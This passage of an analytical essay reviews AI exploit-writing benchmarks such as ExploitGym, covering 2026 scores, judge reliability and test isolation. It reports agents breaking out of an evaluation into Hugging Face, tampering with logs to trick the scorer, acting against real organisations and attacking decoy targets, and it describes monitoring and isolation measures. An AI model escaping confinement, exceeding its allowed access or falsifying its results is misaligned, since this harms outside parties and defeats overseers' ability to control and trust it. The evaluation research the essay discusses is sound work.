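| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

The large number of tasks makes chance less of a problem than in the 2024 studies. The 95% Wilson interval for Mythos Preview's score is 15% to 20%, compared with 62% to 96% for the April 2024 result. But the score still varies between runs. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Berkeley centre behind the benchmark, reports that raising the time limit from two hours to six increased Mythos Preview's successes from 127 to 204. The paper's figure at two hours is 157, so the six-hour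 test was probably a separate run with 30 fewer successes at two hours.

These percentages may understate what the models can do. The researchers don't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Agents solved 239 tasks across all the models and the longer runs, so at least that many are solvable. Mythos Preview solved two-thirds of those in its two-hour run. Some failures also had little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

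The standard protections stopped most of the exploits. With the protections on, Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes, and GPT-5.5 only 21 of 120. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or about $259 per success when failures are included, much more than the $8.80 per success that Fang and colleagues estimated in 2024.

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags, and Mythos Preview 69, without using the intended flaw, so these didn't count as successes. In some of these runs, the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few, it abandoned the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. This is some evidence that agents can find flaws as well as exploit them, but the software is old, and its other flaws may have been described in the models' training data.

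The judges seem fairly reliable. The researchers compared verdicts from two judges, running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, with those of human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts on every run. The Opus judge matched them on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the Opus judge was used for Mythos Preview's runs, which Anthropic helped carry out, so the highest score depends on verdicts from a model made by the same company. This probably had little effect on the score. The experts rejected 28 of the 58 runs, so the Opus judge wrongly accepted about 7% of the bad ones. If it accepted the same share of Mythos Preview's bad runs, about five of the model's 157 successes would be mistakes.

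Huang (2026), in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, reports that the benchmark's code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free reuse, and that the first release contains 869 of the 898 tasks under separate data terms. The models are harder to access. Mythos Preview was not publicly available when the paper came out, and the main tests relied on trusted access with safety filters off. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. A member of the public who reran the benchmark through the ordinary service could therefore get a score near zero, but that would not cast doubt on the published score.

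### Checking that an isolated test is isolated

The flaws in *ExploitGym* are public, so leakage is possible again. Some of the kernel tasks come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits with detailed explanations. The judge can reject an agent that visibly copies one, but it can't detect whether the model learned one in training. At least one success is hard to attribute to leakage, because GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw first reported in October 2025, after its training data ended. It started from five lines of code that had no harmful effect on the normal version of V8. GPT-5.4 failed at this task when the protections were on.

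The researchers blocked almost all internet access so that agents couldn't look up answers, allowing only a short list of sites for installing software and building V8. The block works only if agents can't get around it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed the break-in mainly to an effort to understand the scorer.

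OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the evaluation was *ExploitGym*. Nothing suggests that agents escaped in the tests behind the May paper. But the incident shows that "no internet access" may describe only what the experimenters intended. A model that can exploit real software may also be able to exploit the software that confines it, so this kind of leakage becomes more likely as models improve.

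Researchers therefore need evidence that the isolation held. Before a test, they can try to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment. During the test, they can record all network traffic on a separate machine that the agent can't alter. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute discovered on 28 July that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. This kind of monitoring had alerted its security team to unusual data leaving its systems.

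The success check needs the same protection. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the OpenAI agents tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, partly by tampering with logs. Logs are good evidence of how an agent got its answer only if the agent can't edit them. Researchers can also catch faked results, though not stolen exploits, by running each finished exploit in a fresh environment on both the vulnerable and the patched software.

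How much checking a test needs may depend on the model. After the incident, OpenAI put decoy targets around difficult or impossible *ExploitGym* tasks to see whether models would attack them. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, but OpenAI's announcement of its next model, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the figure at 48%. The new model did not attack the decoys in any test.

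### Newer flaws and private tests

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of *ExploitGym*, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran these tests itself and reports each model's best score across effort levels, so the figures may not be comparable with those from the May paper.

Astra also scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, the set of 41 flaws in V8. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on *ExploitBench*.

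Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ. According to Epoch AI, *ExploitBench* gives credit for partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running arbitrary code. Since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, the new score must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit. Even so, a score of 39% on such recent flaws would be strong evidence of real ability if outsiders could check it. OpenAI also says that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test and that the company is reporting them to the software's maintainers.

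Outside evaluators have also found rapid improvement. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the task length leading models could handle with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. That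 simulation is closer to a full break-in than anything in Heelan's experiment or *ExploitGym*.

AISI has published parts of its testing software but not all its tasks, so outsiders can't check the unpublished ones for the kind of mistakes researchers found in CVE-Bench. AISI's results are useful mainly because they come from a government body and support the same conclusion as tests that anyone can inspect.

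### What this means for the 2024 studies

None of these tests included GPT-4. Most of the flaws in the April 2024 experiment were in web applications, while Heelan and the *ExploitGym* team tested agents on memory flaws. The *ExploitGym* agents also started with an input that triggered the flaw, which is more help than a CVE description usually gives.

Even a closer match would reveal little about GPT-4, because models have improved so quickly. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many *ExploitGym* tasks as GPT-5.4, although the dates in their version names are only seven weeks apart. GPT-5.2's success on QuickJS therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 copied most of its exploits from the web in 2024, and it adds no support for the 87% figure.

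The same rapid improvement makes the 2024 criticisms a poor guide to current models. GPT-4's failure in Rohlf's informal test was a reason to doubt the Illinois group's results, but it is not evidence about GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview. Each of those models has since exploited more than a hundred real flaws under much stricter checks.
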